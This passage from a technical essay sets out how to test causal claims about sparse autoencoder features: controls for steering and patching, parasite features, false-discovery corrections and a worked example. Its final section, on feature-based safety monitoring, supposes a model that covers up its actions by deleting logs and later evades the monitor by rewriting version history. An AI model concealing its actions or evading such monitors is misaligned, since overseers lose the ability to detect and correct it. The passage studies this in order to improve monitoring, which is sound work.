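| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

At a strength of 8, the second feature also began to damage the model's grammar.

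These examples are less conclusive than they look because Ronge and colleagues show only one sampled continuation for each setting. A small change in the probabilities can make a model pick a different word, so the switch to soccer may reveal little about the tennis feature. The probability of "tennis" could have risen steadily as the setting increased from 0 to 2.

Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. But the coffee features' activations were larger in deeper layers, so an edit of the same strength may have been smaller relative to them. This could partly explain why Arad and colleagues, who scaled their edits to the activations, found most of their output features in the last third of the model. Ronge and colleagues describe their cases as examples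 and don't estimate how common such problems are.

Steering at many strengths is a better test than steering at one. The researcher expresses each strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum natural activation and plots the probability of the target word at each one, which gives a dose-response curve. In the example of the later unit, the curve would be flat throughout the natural range and rise only beyond it. She can also set the feature to values it takes on other texts to test whether differences of a normal size affect the output.

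### General damage to the model

A large edit can change a behaviour just by disrupting the model. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and subtracting a "refusal" feature lowers this to 40%. The drop is strong evidence for the label only if subtracting a random direction of the same length has a much smaller effect. If the random direction lowers the rate to 45%, only 5 of the 50 percentage points are specific to the feature. The other 45 could come from nonsense answers that the scoring method doesn't count as refusals.

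A random-direction control works best with several directions, applied at the same layer and token positions as the original edit. Even then, it may be too easy to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model uses, so it may disrupt the model less than a typical feature would. Steering with unrelated features at the same strength is a stricter control.

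The researcher should also test unrelated abilities, as Anthropic did with its general-knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature could pass such a test because steering with it has little effect on anything, so the steered model must both show the intended change and keep its other abilities. Both checks are also needed when steering is meant to stop a model from recognising a safety test, because a damaged model may also stop mentioning the test.

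### Directions that overlap

Steering with one feature can have the effect of steering with others. In the first section's worked example, feature 4 has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding 5 units of it moves the activation vector by (3, 4, 0), the same change as adding 3 units of feature 1 and 4 units of feature 2. If later layers respond only to feature 1's direction, the researcher will credit feature 4 with an effect of that direction.

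Features with similar labels can be hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in layer 18 and chose ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets. Even if steering with one of these features makes the model write about coffee, another may be the main cause when the model writes about coffee without steering.

A feature can also affect words unrelated to its label. One feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responds to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues subtracted it on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature has a label about exposure to hazards. Subtracting it removed the advice to wear protective glasses from a text on chemical experiments, as the label suggests, but it also removed the word "exposure" from a text on photography. So whether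 an edit seems to confirm or contradict a label can depend on the text used to test it.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on how features affect the output. They cite a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, who found that ablation effects correlated much more strongly with attribution than with activation.

To check for overlap, a researcher can run the edited vector through the SAE's encoder and see which other features changed. She can then steer with each of those features separately, and test prompts that share a word with the label but not its meaning.

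### The patching illusion

Patching can also mislead, even though it uses values from real text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can produce an effect that the model doesn't normally have.

Let act_A and act_B be the activation vectors on two prompts, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

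act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

The illusion arises when v combines two perpendicular directions. The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

For example, suppose the vector is (2, 0) on "The Louvre is in" and (−2, 0) on "The Colosseum is in". Only the second number affects later layers, and a higher value favours "Paris". The first number is the disconnected part and the second is the dormant part. If v = (1, 1)/√2, patching along v from the Louvre prompt adds (2, 2) to the Colosseum vector and gives (0, 2). The second number, which was 0 on both prompts, is now 2, so the model moves towards "Paris". Patching the whole vector would give (2, 0), and the answer would not change.

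Checking the size of the edit doesn't reveal the illusion, because the edit has a length of about 2.8, which is less than the distance of 4 between the two natural vectors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a patch of this kind is never longer than the difference between the two natural activations.

MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because many directions among their hidden units have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, and found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching along this direction lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names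 by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components that exchange information. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in the layer's weights, so they argue that the same effect could explain how a researcher might rewrite a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

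One control is to compare the patch with a patch of the whole component. Another is to remove the disconnected part of v and patch along what remains. In the example, (0, 1) remains, and both prompts have the same value in that direction, so the effect disappears. The whole-component comparison isn't decisive by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream, and confirmed with further experiments, also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

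### When the effect may be real

Patching along one direction could instead reveal half of a real mechanism. In the example, the prompts differ along both (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both directions affect the second number, but their effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of directions that cancel exactly.

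In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others defended some of these directions. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the argument, a model may represent information along a direction that later layers use only in part. The fact that later layers don't use part of a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction is illusory.

To see why this is right, suppose we change the natural vectors in the example to (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The model now represents the landmark along (1, 1), although later layers still ignore the first number. Patching along (1, 1) has the same effect as patching the whole vector, and the effect remains after we remove the disconnected part. The result differs from the original example because the part that later layers read now differs between natural prompts.

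### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which a patch links two directions that the model may use for unrelated purposes. They start with the absurd hypothesis that a model writes "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". If a normal English model gains a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, its behavior doesn't change. Yet patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number can make gender appear to control the verb.

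They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction r, which separates two groups of prompts, with a steering direction s, which changes the output when an edit moves far enough along it. If r and s are at right angles, the patch in their proof is

h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) (r + λs)

where h_base is the vector to edit, h_source the vector from the other prompt, and λ a constant. The patch measures a difference along r and writes part of it along s.

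Suppose a prompt about a man and a prompt about a woman differ by at least 8 along r, while two prompts about the same gender differ by at most 1. Along s, every prompt lies between −3 and −2, and the model writes a singular verb below −1 and a plural one above 1. With λ = 0.75, patching from a woman prompt into a man prompt moves the vector at least 6 units along s, so even a prompt that starts at −3 reaches at least 3 and gets a plural verb. Patching between two man prompts moves it at most 0.75 units, so even a prompt that starts at −2 gets no higher than −1.25 and keeps its singular verb.

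A suitable λ exists whenever

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

The left side is the smallest distance between any prompt and a threshold on s, divided by the largest difference within a group along r. In the example, this is 1/1 = 1. On the right, ε_max is the largest distance of any prompt from zero along s, δ_steer is the threshold, and 2δ_disc is the minimum separation of the groups along r. The right side is therefore (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5, so the condition holds. The condition doesn't require the model to connect r and s.

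According to the theorem, under this condition some invertible linear map makes the model pass the causal abstraction test for the false hypothesis. The proof also appears to require that the model's unedited answers agree with the hypothesis. This assumption is reasonable for a task the model can do, but not for the gender example, where the unedited model writes "is" after "The woman". A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers the rotations that DAS normally uses.

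Sutter and colleagues extended DAS with a linear map in two dimensions. With 400 training pairs, they found a patch in Pythia-1B that made the subject's gender influence whether the verb was singular or plural. They found similar patches in two other models, and in GPT-2 Medium the ordinary rotations worked about as well. In another test, they made Llama 3.1 8B's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. On average, the patch raised the probability of the target answer ("positive" or "negative") relative to the other by a factor of 37.

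The second case study tests a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B uses an internal variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers, which it does with 99.1% accuracy. If so, inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into the computation of 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. At layer 20, a trained patch reliably produced such changes.

The researchers then trained patches to change the answer by other amounts when they swapped the carry value. For every amount from 1 to 10, the patch succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when it carries a one, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry value.

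Sutter and colleagues also ablated the two-dimensional subspace that contains the patch's direction. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they ablated random subspaces. Changing this subspace can therefore change the sum, but the model hardly relies on it to add. They caution that other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablation, and that the model could still represent the carry in a non-linear form.

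As a further control, they moved activations to points throughout the subspace and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the parasite features, activations for both groups of prompts lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated the groups was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

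An SAE feature could have the same flaw, because its encoder reads one direction and its decoder writes another. Sutter and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. SAEs are probably less vulnerable than DAS, since their training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than a particular effect on the output. The same controls would work for a feature. Researchers could ablate it on ordinary text and check whether the method that found it also finds support for an absurd hypothesis.

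### SAEs with random parts

A successful edit may also say little about whether training found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with ones in which they had restricted some of the weights to random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
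- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and have 73,728 features each. The best-known results are close, at 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of predictions made from feature labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing here tests how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept. But these comparisons don't all use the same baseline, as the table for BatchTopK SAEs shows.

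| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, a trained mask selects which feature activations to transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

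An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, because it would get 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor by that standard, and only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE. The researchers also report near-ties in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, but the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so we can learn little from those near-ties.

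The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.71 and 0.68. With completely fixed directions from the same kind of random start, it was 0.56. So learning helps, but a fairly small amount is enough to match full training.

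The tie still makes editing scores weaker evidence about individual features. The mask can combine many features, and a large set of partly random directions can add up to a useful edit even if none of them matches a direction the model uses. The edit does change the output, but that doesn't show that the SAE has divided the activations into the units the model uses.

An experiment with artificial data supports this caution. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

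The control is to train a partly random SAE on the same activations, select features from it in the same way, and repeat the edit. Only an advantage over this baseline is evidence that full training found better features. The comparison also needs several training runs, because the trained SAE's editing score in the table varied by about 0.05 between runs but differed from the soft-frozen decoder's score by only 0.01.

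## What evidence a causal claim about a feature needs

A feature can pass one of the tests above and fail another, so what a researcher can claim about it depends on which tests she has run. The table lists five common claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active on these texts. | Its activations on a stated set of texts, including weak activations | Which property of the texts activates it |
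| The feature tracks this property. | Comparisons matched for likely confounds, counterexamples and rewordings | Whether the output depends on the feature |
| A specified edit to the feature changes the output. | The edit itself, compared with similar edits to other features, on new prompts | Whether the feature has this effect when nobody edits it |
| The feature carries part of the input's normal effect on the output. | Patching between natural inputs, with the share of the total effect that passes through the feature | How much of the effect takes other routes |
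| The feature is the main mechanism. | A large share of the total effect, and tests of the other routes | Whether the same holds on other kinds of prompt |

### What each claim leaves open

Top-activating examples can't confirm a label that someone wrote from them. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an undated web page that grades SAE features against standards from several sciences, calls checking a label this way circular. It suggests testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, where a feature for deception should stay inactive. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) notes that automatically written labels tend to be too broad, which makes such tests more important.

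An accurate label doesn't show what effect a feature has on the model's output. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often features that pass a test of association also pass a test of effect. The researchers trained four SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each feature, they found the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active, then kept the 150 features with the strongest associations in each SAE.

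They then subtracted each feature's contribution on separate texts. A feature passed if this made the model worse at predicting the feature's own token, and if the harm to that prediction exceeded the harm to predictions of other tokens by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the 405 features with enough data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but had a different associated token.

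The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the strongly associated features failed the test. The test may even have made success more likely, because it linked features to the next token. Labels written from the text a feature responds to would probably predict its effects less well.

Failing this test doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. To see what the test could detect, the researchers used the model's gradients to compute directions that should affect a chosen token, then ablated those too. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, the ablations often had the wrong relative effect, so the researchers could not validate the test. When they instead activated features in places where those features are normally inactive, 65% passed this second test, and 70% passed at least one of the two.

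A sentence such as "the uncertainty feature makes the model refuse" needs separate evidence for the label and for the effect.

To show that a feature plays a causal role in normal use, a researcher has to compare natural inputs and rule out the patching illusion. Even then, the feature may not be the main mechanism. Suppose one feature accounts for 25% of an effect and ten others account for 7.5% each. The first is the largest contributor, but the other ten together account for 75% of the effect.

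Cautious wording doesn't change which of these claims an author is making. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) graded 186 claims from 50 papers on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention, and what would have happened otherwise. It put hedged claims such as "may encode" on the same rung as unhedged ones, but with lower confidence. Language models classified the claims, and 84% of the 43 checked against the original papers needed no correction.

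### A proposal to disclose assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) proposes that researchers who make such claims must state their identification assumptions. These are the conditions that have to hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For example, an economist who compares the wages of people who did and didn't take a training course has to assume that the two groups were otherwise comparable. Economists are expected to state such assumptions, though they still argue about them.

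Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind four interpretability methods and explain why the usual evidence doesn't test them:

| Method | What it assumes | Why the usual evidence isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The chosen components cover every causal route. The patch doesn't activate dormant routes. The output measure captures the behaviour. | The effect of a patch can travel along a dormant or parallel route. |
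| SAEs | The dictionary matches the model's own features. Features can't be divided further, each stands for one concept, and together they include everything causally relevant. | Steering shows that a feature matters, not that it is one of the model's own units. |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention. The search found a real match and not an artefact. | A high score can come from a false match that the optimiser learned. |
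| Probing with ablation | The concept occupies a few neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that concept. | Ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the concept widely. |

Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger SAE were missing from the smaller one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs find a single correct set of features.

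Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to find out how often authors state their assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Three included some sensitivity analysis, but none included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. The remaining two papers, which made that separation, were mainly about how such methods fail.

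In a second survey, two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how the study resolved disagreements.

This second survey is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clear disclosures would be easy to identify, but unclear coding rules could also explain it.

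The ten-paper survey is more informative, but one person coded the papers, which were not a random sample. It also contains at least one factual mistake, describing Bricken and colleagues as studying features in GPT-2 when they used a one-layer model.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that the surveys can't show how common the problem is, and rest their proposal on the logic of causal claims. They ask authors to do five things:

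1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

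Some causal claims about a feature need less evidence than others. An interpretability researcher can run the model with and without an edit to the feature and compare the outputs. She can then claim that the edit lowered a particular logit on those prompts without assuming that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) found the model's own features. She needs that assumption if she also claims that the model itself uses the feature as a unit.

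### The case against heavy requirements

Testing every feature thoroughly would take a lot of compute. Ablating each of 16,384 features on 100 prompts takes more than 1.6 million runs, before any controls. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing results with random directions and other baselines, repeating the analysis with different random seeds, and reporting unfavourable results too. They admit that large studies may not have the resources to do this across all the dimensions they propose.

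Exploratory work has to come before a precise hypothesis. A researcher who had to justify every assumption before looking at a list of features might never find the interesting ones. Some researchers may also regard interpretability as engineering, where an edit that works can be enough.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so there is no agreed answer to check a test's results against. Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones and that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis. Authors could also satisfy a disclosure rule by copying the same paragraph into every paper.

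These objections count against applying every test to every feature, but much less against matching each claim to its evidence. A researcher can screen features with simple tests, call the results candidates, and run the more demanding tests on the few she wants to make a causal claim about. Lin and Liu exempt papers that describe their results without causal language. An engineer who reports only that an edit reduced errors, and by how much, doesn't have to explain the mechanism.

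Checking the tests themselves is more important when there is no ground truth. Researchers can check them on small models with known structure, or with directions whose effects they can predict. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tried such directions and found that its ablation test was reliable in one model but not in the other. Lin and Liu want reviewers to look for assumptions that a specific finding could overturn, in order to discourage copied paragraphs.

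### Selecting on some prompts and testing on others

Some false findings come from chance. If none of an SAE's 16,384 features is associated with a behaviour, and a researcher tests each one at the 1% level, she should expect 16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 164 to pass. If 40 features are associated with the behaviour and all 40 pass, about 163 others will pass by chance, so about four out of five of the 203 features that pass will be false positives.

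The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false positive below 1% requires a p-value below 0.01/16,384, or about 0.0000006, for each feature. Such a strict threshold misses many real associations.

An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the first k features. Here m is the number of tests and q is the allowed rate. With m = 16,384 and q = 0.1, the 100th p-value would have to be at most 0.0006. Guo and colleagues applied this procedure within each task when they selected features with FDFI.

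Selecting the features with the largest estimated effects also exaggerates the size of those effects. Suppose all 16,384 features have a true effect of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.4, because it is the most extreme of thousands of random errors. On new prompts, the same feature's estimated effect will be zero on average. A researcher should therefore select features on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another.

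The two sets should not share templates or documents. If she also uses the data to train the SAE, she needs a third set. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to assign tokens to features and 20% to test the ablations.

She should then report the size of the effect with a confidence interval, because with enough prompts even a change of 0.001 logits can be statistically significant, though it would almost never affect an answer. The interval also has to account for related observations. A thousand tokens from ten documents are not a thousand independent measurements, so it is safer to average the effect within each document and calculate the interval from those ten averages.

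Researchers usually try several analyses, so readers also need to know which were planned. Guo and colleagues label each of their analyses as specified in advance or added later.

### Knockoffs

A feature can also predict a behaviour only because it tends to be active alongside another feature that predicts that behaviour. Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* by using Model-X knockoffs to test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features under study, while controlling the false discovery rate.

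For each feature, Enkhbayar generates an artificial copy called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but he creates them without using the labels, so a knockoff can't add any information about them. He then trains one classifier on all the features and knockoffs together and computes

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

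If a feature adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W above t. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, if 50 features have W of at least 0.2 and four have W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (4 + 1)/50 = 0.1. With q = 0.1, the method can select all 50, and on average no more than a tenth of its selections will be false.

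Enkhbayar applied this to film reviews labelled positive or negative, using an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M. He took the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 features that had the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. The method selected 129 of them, about a quarter, with q = 0.1. It found no evidence that the other 383 highly active features added information about the review's sentiment.

He concludes that the other three quarters carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not how many real associations it misses. He also describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, although the method relies on useless features producing such values by chance.

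The guarantee depends on the knockoffs imitating the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which SAE activations don't follow.

Even perfect knockoffs would not rule out confounds. In the earlier example, where wrong answers often contain digits, the digit feature does help predict mistakes, so a knockoff test would correctly select it. Enkhbayar's labels also describe the reviews, not the model's output. He acknowledges that the associations he finds don't necessarily imply causal importance.

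### Testing an intervention while watching the results

Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop once the effect looks convincing, which makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. If there is no effect and a researcher runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, she has about a 19% chance of getting a significant result at least once. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) links this practice to the wider failure of scientific results to replicate.

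Anytime-valid methods let a researcher check her results as often as she likes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies them to interventions on neural networks. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then scores each run from 0 to 1. For patching, 0 means the patch restored none of the original behaviour and 1 means it restored all of it.

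If she fixes the number of runs n in advance, a simple 95% interval for the average score extends on either side by

√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

which is 0.030 for 2,000 runs. To make the interval valid at every possible stopping point, Asiaee divides the 5% chance of error among them and gives less to each later one. At 2,000 runs, the interval then extends by 0.070.

A more efficient version treats the test as a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be 0.5, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will be higher. After each score Y, her money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − 0.5). She chooses λ before seeing Y. If the average really is 0.5, the bets are fair, and the chance that her money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so she can reject 0.5 at the 5% level as soon as her money reaches 20. If λ is 0.5 and every score is 0.97, her money grows by 23.5% per run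 and passes 20 after 15 runs.

Asiaee tested this on sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Patching these heads restored 96 to 97% of the behaviour on average. For the largest set, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the average was at least 90%, while the simple method needed 1,875. But the scores can't go below 0, so a patch that makes the answer worse counts the same as one that does nothing.

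The results also depend on the interventions chosen. In a small image classifier, Asiaee compared the original network with a compressed version while swapping the values of hidden units between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. We could estimate either number precisely and still not know which interventions matter for the claim. Asiaee makes the same distinction as Lin and Liu, writing that the method improves the estimate of a stated effect but can't show that the explanation captures the model's causal structure.

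*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies the betting approach to SAE features. Each feature has its own running total, which grows as ablations provide evidence that the feature is necessary. The e-BH procedure then controls the false discovery rate, even though the results for different features are related. With 89 candidates and a 5% rate, to accept six features, each of their totals must reach 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297 times the starting amount.

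On the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Khera's method accepted six of 89 candidate features, while knockoffs selected none. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict a label, while Khera's method tests whether the model's output depends on the feature, so the comparison doesn't show that one method is better.

### One feature through the whole sequence

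Suppose a researcher asks a model where people were born and tells it to answer with a country or "Unknown". Half of the 1,200 questions are about famous people and half are about people with invented names. She uses 600 questions to explore and sets the other 600 aside. The two sets share no names or wordings. She measures the output as the logit of "Unknown" minus the highest logit of any country.

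She ranks the 16,384 features of an SAE by contrastive selection, and feature 7301 comes first. Its average activation is 6.0 for invented names and 1.0 for famous ones, a difference that remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. She labels it "unfamiliar personal name" based on its top-activating examples.

A matched contrast is needed because the invented names are split into more tokens than the famous ones. Among names with the same number of tokens, in questions with the same wording, the averages are 5.0 and 1.2. The difference falls from 5.0 to 3.8, so name length explained some of it but not most.

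**Counterexamples.** Before testing the label, she decides that the feature should be active on at least 80% of reworded questions about invented people and at most 20% of close counterexamples. The label passes because the feature is active on 91 of 100 reworded questions, 7 of 100 questions about invented towns and 9 of 100 questions about famous people with unusual names.

**Attribution.** The output measure averages 2.0 for invented names and −2.4 for famous ones in the matched pairs, so the total effect is 4.4. She plans to lower the feature's activation on invented names from 5.0 to 1.2, its average for famous names. The gradient is 0.25 per unit of activation, so she expects the measure to fall by 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95.

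Ablating the feature lowers the measure by 1.1. Patching in the value from each question's matched partner instead has the same average effect. That drop is a quarter of the total effect, so the feature is unlikely to be the main mechanism.

She steers the feature by setting it to several higher values on questions about famous people. Its highest activation in the 600 questions was 9.

| Activation | Change in the output measure |
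|---|---|
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +1.3 |
| 9 | +2.1 |
| 45 | The model repeats itself |

The effect grows steadily within the natural range, so it doesn't depend on extreme values. But even at 9, the measure rises only from −2.4 to −0.3, and the model's output still slightly favors a country on average.

As controls, she edits 50 other randomly chosen features with similar activations, using changes of the same length. The largest fall any of them causes on invented names is 0.3. If feature 7301 were no different from these controls, it would have the largest effect of the 51 only about 2% of the time.

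**Held-out replication.** She runs the same ablation on the 600 questions she set aside. The measure falls by 0.9 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.1). The total effect on these questions is 4.3, so the feature's share is 21%. She reports 21% rather than the earlier 25%, which selection may have inflated.

She also checks whether the effect survives rewording, using a score from Barez and colleagues. For a single question, the score is the square of the average effect divided by the average of the squared effects, so it is 1 if every wording gives the same effect. Four wordings of one question give effects of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.81/0.845, or about 0.96.

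**A second SAE.** Finally, she trains another SAE from a different random start on the same activations. She had decided that the new SAE should contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to feature 7301 and at least half its effect. The closest feature has a similarity of 0.55, and ablating it lowers the measure by only 0.2. Ablating it together with two other features, one for rare surnames and one for fictional characters, lowers the measure by 0.8.

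Feature 7301 fails this step. The model's activations still contain information about unfamiliar names that affects the answer, but the second SAE divides it among three features. The earlier measurements remain valid because they concern an edit along a known direction. But the 21% share depends on how the first SAE divides the activations, so she can't claim that the model itself uses this direction as a unit.

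She can still write:

> In this model, on questions about where a person was born, feature 7301 of this SAE responds to unfamiliar personal names. Setting it to its average value for famous names lowers the model's preference for "Unknown" by 0.9 logits (95% interval 0.7 to 1.1), about a fifth of the total effect of using an invented name. A second SAE had no matching feature.

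## Feature evidence in monitoring and safety assessments

A researcher can use a feature to find suspicious transcripts among thousands of ordinary ones if its activation accompanies suspicious behaviour often enough. She doesn't have to show that the feature causes the behaviour. AI developers use features this way, but they also cite them in published safety assessments, where some of the claims are causal.

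### When an association is enough

Using features without causal evidence is easiest to justify when the model didn't produce the outcome being studied. In the news headline work that Peng and colleagues describe, the outcome is whether people click, and the model only reads the headlines. Ablating a feature would change the model's output but reveal nothing about the people clicking. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same idea to any collection of documents. A "reader" model processes each document, an SAE encodes its activations, and the researchers keep each feature's highest activation. The result is a table with a row for each document and a column for each concept.

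Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best suited to looking for concepts that nobody had thought to specify. Researchers can get a hypothesis from a feature even if nothing in the model depends on that feature, because they will test the hypothesis on new data anyway.

The advantage of SAE features is less clear when the researcher already knows what she wants to detect. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE features gave classifiers no advantage over the raw activations, so an ordinary probe is the simpler choice when good labelled examples exist. Features may help more when such examples are hard to collect. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks gives this as one reason SAE features beat other methods on a task that involved detecting regular expressions (patterns for searching text), although he found it a bit surprising that good examples were hard to get for this task.

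The best direction for detecting a property can be a poor one for steering. StefanHex points out in *StefanHex's Shortform* that this happens even without a confound. Suppose a model represents whether a statement is true along (1, 0) and an unrelated property along (0.6, 0.8). The best probe for truth reads along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the unrelated property and so ignores it. This makes the probe a good monitor, but adding one unit of (0.8, −0.6) to the activations raises truth by 1.25 units and also lowers the unrelated property by 0.75.

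### When the confound and the behaviour separate

Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, and in 1,000 of them the model covers up something it did. One feature responds to deleted log files. It is active on 90% of the cover-ups and 5% of the rest, so it flags 900 cover-ups and 49,950 other transcripts. Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct, but the feature is still useful because the same number of randomly chosen transcripts would contain only about 51 cover-ups.

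A later model hides its actions by rewriting a project's version history instead of deleting logs. The feature is active on only 10% of these cover-ups, so it flags just 100. The total number of flags falls from 50,850 to 50,050, a change too small to alert anyone. To notice the problem, the developer would have to keep reading some unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 5,000 would contain, on average, about 0.5 missed cover-ups with the first model and 4.7 with the second.

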